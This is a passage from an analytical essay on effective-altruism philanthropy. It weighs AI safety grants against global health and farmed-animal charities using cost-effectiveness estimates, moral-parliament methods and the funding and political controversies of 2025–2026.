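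A critic could reply that donors should count only the effects they have some way of estimating. This is reasonable for a donor who cares only about people alive now, since most of the unpredictable effects fall on people born later. But the deaths of everyone now alive still count, so that donor must still ask whether $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 41,000. The reply is harder for a longtermist to accept, because it leaves out most of what they care about.

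Advocates might say that AI safety grants are meant to improve the far future, whereas bed nets affect it by accident. That is some reason to expect the grants to have a good effect, provided that they reduce the risk and that humanity's future would be worth having if it survived. The argument doesn't help a donor who is clueless about either condition.

### Precaution and waiting

Some people apply the precautionary principle to unknown dangers. In its strong form, it forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. An AI safety grant might backfire, a health grant might leave humanity exposed to danger from AI, and a ban on advanced AI might prevent medical advances that would have saved lives. The principle seems to favor one option only when people consider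 one of these dangers and ignore the others.

Sunstein is more sympathetic to a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which is to take measures against the worst case if they don't cost too much. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would probably qualify. A $1 billion grant less clearly qualifies, because the donor could have saved 200,000 lives with the money. This rule supports spending something on AI risk, but not putting AI risk before other causes.

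Another response to ignorance is to find out more before deciding. Suppose a donor gives the optimistic model a 2% probability and the pessimistic one 98%. Funding AI safety would save about 165,000 lives on average, so the donor chooses health and saves 200,000. If the donor could first learn which model was true, they would fund AI safety in the 2% case and health otherwise, and save

0.02 × 8.2 million + 0.98 × 200,000 = 360,000

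lives on average. The donor could spend up to about $440 million of the $1 billion on the answer and still do as much good as by giving everything to health immediately. Real studies won't settle the question so neatly, but a donor who rejects AI safety by a small margin has a strong reason to pay for better evidence about what the grants achieve.

A donor who already favours AI safety has more to lose by waiting. If they give the optimistic model a 10% probability, they can save about 820,000 lives on average by funding AI safety today, or a million by learning the truth first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance that the answer comes too late for AI safety grants to help is below about 22%.

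Governments face the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts wrote for a large group of countries, calls it an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, with limited evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before it is ready.

The usual argument for acting early is that some mistakes are permanent. Nobody can reverse an extinction or recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded, while a legislature can repeal a rule that proves unnecessary. But early action can also cause permanent losses. People can die while a rule delays a treatment, and a donor can't recover money spent on the wrong research.

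Whether to wait also depends on what evidence might arrive. A donor who waits will never get proof that a grant has prevented a catastrophe, but experiments and incidents may show within a few years whether safety methods work on more capable systems and whether companies adopt research that outsiders paid for. These results could move a donor across the 2.4% threshold in either direction.

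## Dividing money between causes, and what AI risk displaces

A donor who can't choose between AI safety and health charities may fund both. Coefficient Giving funds both, along with work on farmed animals and several other causes.

### Why one foundation backs several worldviews

Karnofsky gave the reasons in his 2016 essay *Worldview Diversification*, which proposed putting substantial sums behind every worldview the foundation found highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. For example, someone who cares about future generations as much as people alive today and thinks AI may kill everyone will want to fund AI safety, while someone who trusts only measured results will prefer malaria nets.

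His clearest example compared the best health charities with campaigns to stop companies buying eggs from caged hens. He estimated that the campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's. If a hen counts a hundredth as much, the campaigns are still 100 times better, and if hens don't count at all, they do no good. The two causes are roughly equal only if the right weight falls in a narrow range, so a donor who acts on a single best guess will give everything to one of them and could be badly wrong.

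Karnofsky thought it was better to split the money between worldviews, partly because the best grants under each one run out. He also imagined people with different values making a deal before they knew whose values would control the money, and thought they would agree to share it. A split also has the practical benefit of giving a foundation staff in several fields, which makes it easier to change direction.

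The shares came from judgement rather than a formula. In 2018 Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of the available capital for work aimed at the long-term future, and about a tenth for straightforward charity of the kind GiveWell recommends.

Critics can fairly ask why the share should be a half and not a third. The answer may depend on how the staff count worldviews, since global health might get two shares if they treat saving lives and raising incomes as two worldviews instead of one. Separate budgets can also miss good grants. If a $10 million project is worth $9 million to the AI team and $5 million to the health team, neither would fund it alone, although together they value it at $14 million.

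Berger's more recent standard avoids arbitrary shares by requiring that an extra dollar do roughly the same good in any of the foundation's funds. But to apply it, the staff need a common measure for freeing a hen from its cage, saving a child from malaria and slightly reducing the risk of extinction. Karnofsky's argument for splitting the budget started from doubt about how to make that comparison.

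### What diminishing returns can justify

A donor with no moral uncertainty may still have a reason to split their money between causes. Suppose the world already spends $1 billion on AI safety, and the next dollar there does three times as much good as a dollar for health. Suppose also that each doubling of AI safety spending removes the same amount of risk, while returns in health stay constant. An extra dollar does more good in AI safety until total spending there reaches $3 billion. A foundation with $4 billion should therefore give $2 billion to each cause, but one with $500 million should give it all to AI safety.

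This works only if the causes start out fairly close in cost-effectiveness. On the optimistic estimate used earlier, AI safety saves about 40 times as many lives per dollar as health charities, so a donor would spend about $40 billion on it before giving anything to health. On the pessimistic estimate, AI safety would get nothing. A foundation that splits a $2 billion budget equally either assumes that the causes are close or has some other reason, such as fairness between worldviews.

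### Giving moral views a vote

Bostrom and Ord have suggested that a donor imagine a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how likely the donor thinks it is to be right. Rethink Priorities turned the idea into an online tool. Users choose a mix of views, which differ on questions such as how much animals and future people matter and how much risk to accept. They then choose a set of projects and a method for reaching a decision.

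The method can matter as much as the views. Here is a made-up parliament of three views, with each view's scores out of ten for three causes.

| View and its share of seats | Health | AI safety | Farmed animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only people alive now (45%) | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Counts future generations equally (35%) | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gives animals great weight (20%) | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The same scores can lead to four different budgets.

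| Method | Health | AI safety | Farmed animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the view with the most seats | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fund the cause with the highest average score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Let each view spend its own share | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Bargain | 36% | 53% | 11% |

The bargaining row uses the mathematician John Nash's method. It picks the split that maximises the product of the views' scores, with each score raised to the power of that view's share of seats. AI safety gets more than its supporters' 35% because people who count only the living also see some value in it. Unlike separate budgets, bargaining can produce this kind of compromise.

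Averaging has a different problem, because it requires all the views to use the same scale. If people who count future generations multiply their scores by a thousand, on the grounds that far more lives are at stake, AI safety wins even if their view has only 1% of the seats. The result also depends on attitudes to risk. If people who count only the living dislike gifts that will probably achieve nothing, and cut their score for AI safety from 4 to 0.5, the average for AI safety falls from 5.5 to 3.9 and health wins with 5.25.

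Rethink Priorities has also built a cross-cause model that compares projects by the good they do per dollar. For a project on existential risk, users enter its cost, the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is harmful, how much risk it removes and how long humanity's future might be. For an animal project, they enter how many animals it helps, by how much, and how much weight animals get. The model draws thousands of random combinations from plausible ranges for these inputs. In many of them, a project on existential risk achieves nothing, so its average value depends on a small number of large successes. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will value the project much less than that average.

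Campaigns for caged hens did much better. Rethink Priorities found them cost-effective under nearly every type and level of risk aversion it tried. Using its own weights for animals, it also found that they did more than ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets.

### Farmed animals as a rival

Someone who rejects premise 5 needn't favour global health. They may think the money would do more good for farmed animals.

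In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that a chicken's welfare range, the gap between the best and worst it can feel, is about a third of a human's. It based this on studies of chickens' behaviour and physiology and on several theories of what those traits imply about feelings. In 2019 it had estimated that corporate campaigns improve between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. If the true figure is 40, and leaving a cage improves a hen's year by a tenth of the value of a good year, then a dollar does as much good as four good years of a hen's life.

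| Use of the money | Cost of doing as much good as one year of human life |
|---|---|
| Hens, if each counts a third as much as a human | $0.75 |
| AI safety, optimistic estimate | about $4 |
| Hens, if each counts 1% as much | $25 |
| Health charities | about $80 |
| Hens, if each counts 0.1% as much | $250 |
| AI safety, pessimistic estimate | about $30,000 |

On these assumptions, money spent on hens does more good than money given to health charities if a hen counts for more than about 0.3% of a human. It also does more good than the optimistic estimate for AI safety if a hen counts for more than about 7%. Someone who thinks chickens feel nothing will reject both results. An advocate of AI safety can also reply that the table leaves out future generations. But an advocate who says that AI safety does more good even if only the living count has to explain why living animals are excluded.

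### Whether the money would have gone to health

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for leaving the global poor behind. Using a public database of grants, it reports that Coefficient Giving gave about $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk and around $150 million to global health and development. But Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has received much more money than AI for many years.

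Both can be right, because Jacobin describes one funder in one year and Robinson the whole movement over a longer period. GiveWell's grants in 2025 were larger than Coefficient Giving's spending on AI, even without counting other health donors. In 2026 the two sums should be roughly equal, so "much more" may no longer be true.

These totals don't show whether spending on AI reduced spending on health. Open Philanthropy planned to give about $100 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations from 2023 to 2025, down from $350 million in 2022. Spending on AI may explain the cut, but so may the fall in the value of the foundation's assets. In 2026 it increased funding for both causes, but it could have given the AI money to health, so growth in the health budget doesn't remove the opportunity cost.

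What giving to AI safety displaces also depends on the donor. A software engineer who switches her donations from malaria charities to AI safety moves money out of health, but an Anthropic employee who donates shares he would otherwise have kept invested does not. If a campaign raises $100 million for AI safety, and $30 million of it would have gone to charities that save a life for $5,000, those charities save 6,000 fewer people. For donors willing to give to either cause, the right comparison is still the 20,000 people that the full $100 million could save.

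Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* alleges that the movement planned conversions like the engineer's from the start. It draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that leaders used global poverty to attract recruits and then steered them towards AI. The article also quotes several insiders who advised keeping quiet about AI in public. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that global poverty is "dwarfed by existential risk mitigation" if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, though he added that saving a life in a poor country is still good.

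The quotations are good evidence that some people chose their public message tactically, and a recruit who felt misled could fairly complain. They are weaker evidence that the poverty work was a pretence. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which expects the donations to save over 340,000 lives. People also change their minds for honest reasons. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told Khaleej Times that the focus on AI put him off at first, but he now thinks he was "totally wrong about it".

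### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Another complaint is that attention to existential risk crowds out attention to the harm AI already does, such as discrimination by hiring software or fraud using cloned voices. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said in 2023 that putting hypothetical existential harms first shifts money and legislative attention away from existing ones. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the fear of extinction a ghost story that was hijacking attention. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk.

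The complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a claim about cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, one of which is that this talk increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that wouldn't show that it drew attention away from present harms, since a boom might make people notice them more.

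Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

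This is strong evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry, but reading a few headlines in a survey isn't the same as being exposed to years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

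Google searches after the spring of 2023, when extinction was suddenly in the headlines, offer some weaker evidence about those questions. Searches for leading critics of AI's present harms, including Buolamwini and Whittaker, stayed at about the same level or rose. When searches about existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell slightly and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose slightly. For most other topics, the connection was too weak to distinguish from chance. ChatGPT was also making people curious about AI in general, so these figures can't isolate the effect of talk about extinction.

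The evidence from governments was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as larger dangers. At Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias. On the day the summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned AI's present effects.

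None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. The foundations might have given $100 million or $300 million. People can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time to debate bills. To measure displacement, researchers would need to find out which proposals a funder or a committee dropped to make room for work on existential risk.

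Present harms can be neglected for reasons other than fear of extinction. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, Genevieve Smith finds that the administration's March 2026 recommendations for AI legislation don't address algorithmic discrimination, transparency or environmental effects, and address privacy only for children. The administration treats fear of an AI takeover as a hoax, so it is very unlikely to have left those subjects out to focus on existential risk. Smith attributes the omissions to a belief that technology is neutral and that regulation gets in the way.

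### Who decides, and who profits

Voters can't remove Moskovitz and Tuna if they dislike how the couple's foundation spends its money. The New Republic says effective altruism encourages deference to a chosen elite and helps the very rich justify their wealth. It also objects to ranking people's needs by cost, as in comparing a programme that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners into work with malaria nets, which it says might save eight lives a week for the same money. GiveWell's estimate puts the number at about two, but the lower figure doesn't answer the complaint that donors shouldn't use a spreadsheet to decide whose needs count.

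This objection applies to big philanthropy in general. A billionaire who buys malaria nets is also unelected and affects the health policy of countries where he can't vote. The objection is stronger when donors pay to change laws. In ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, compares AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He thinks supporters of both want a small, enlightened group to restrict everyone else for their own good. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about coercion, this criticism counts against a campaign for licensing AI models but not against research into how the models work.

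Donations funded by AI company shares create a different problem. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the companies' valuations. A charity whose donors hold Anthropic shares might hesitate to recommend something that would halve the share price, even if nobody asked it to keep quiet. Under Anthropic's own policy, outside reviewers of its safety claims should have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer reports that Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

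People in the field also judge its importance. Jacobin says AI safety funding mostly circulates within a self-selecting community, through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. The same funders often pay both the researchers and the people who assess or report on their work. Besides funding Transformer, Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's money, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. That article, in a conservative student newspaper, also alleges a premeditated campaign for a slowdown, but shared funders and people's previous jobs are poor evidence of a plan. The institute's forecasting tournament also produced the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and an organisation captured by its funders would be unlikely to invent such a low number.

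Reviewers in a close-knit field can be honest and still give donors little information. Suppose half of all projects are useful, and the reviewers approve 90% of the useful ones and 80% of the useless ones, because they like their colleagues' ideas. Their approval raises the chance that a project is useful from 50% to only 53%. An outside reviewer who approved 90% of the useful projects but only 30% of the useless ones would raise it to 75%. Donors could pay for such reviewers, including some who think the whole cause is overrated.

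### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". His adviser David Sacks said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was pushing for regulation that could put America at a disadvantage against its competitors.

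A memo then circulated in the White House accusing the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and future people over the living. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes the memo to a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House. The memo listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built the movement's network, though he says he isn't a member. Democrats have criticized the movement too. One donor to the party, who has invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs are crazy and dangerous.

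The memo describes a real moral disagreement. Many people think they owe more to their family and fellow citizens than to strangers, and more to any human than to a shrimp. But someone who believes this can still worry about AI, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill their family too. How much a donor values foreigners and shrimp matters much more when choosing between causes. A donor who puts Americans first has little reason to buy malaria nets for Nigeria, so the memo's values count against global health at least as much as against AI safety.

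Jacobin, on the left, wants more of the money to reach the global poor, while the Trump administration wants American companies to build AI faster. Jacobin also attacks the cause itself, saying that nobody has a technical plan for making AI safe and that a problem can't be neglected when Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion. The first point is a serious challenge to premise 2, although research can lower a risk without removing it. In the second, Jacobin confuses safety with the AI business, since investors are mostly paying for products and future profits.

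Defenders reply that critics have avoided the main question. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted by Hindustan Times, says that people who want to speed up AI find it easier to attack the movement than its argument. The editorial credits effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress. It also grants that they reach some odd conclusions, and that they probably sped up the technology they feared by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some critics of the Trump administration call its campaign against the movement a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

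The Economist is right that a funder's motives don't affect how dangerous AI is. But motives do matter when donors have to take someone's word for what a grant will achieve, as they usually do in AI safety. A donor who distrusts the field should therefore lower their estimate of what its projects achieve, but need not change their estimate of the risk.

Political hostility can also reduce what the money achieves. A campaign for federal regulation is less likely to succeed when the president calls the danger a hoax, especially if its opponents can trace its funding to a movement he has attacked. Hostility has much less effect on an experiment that tests whether a model is hiding its aims.
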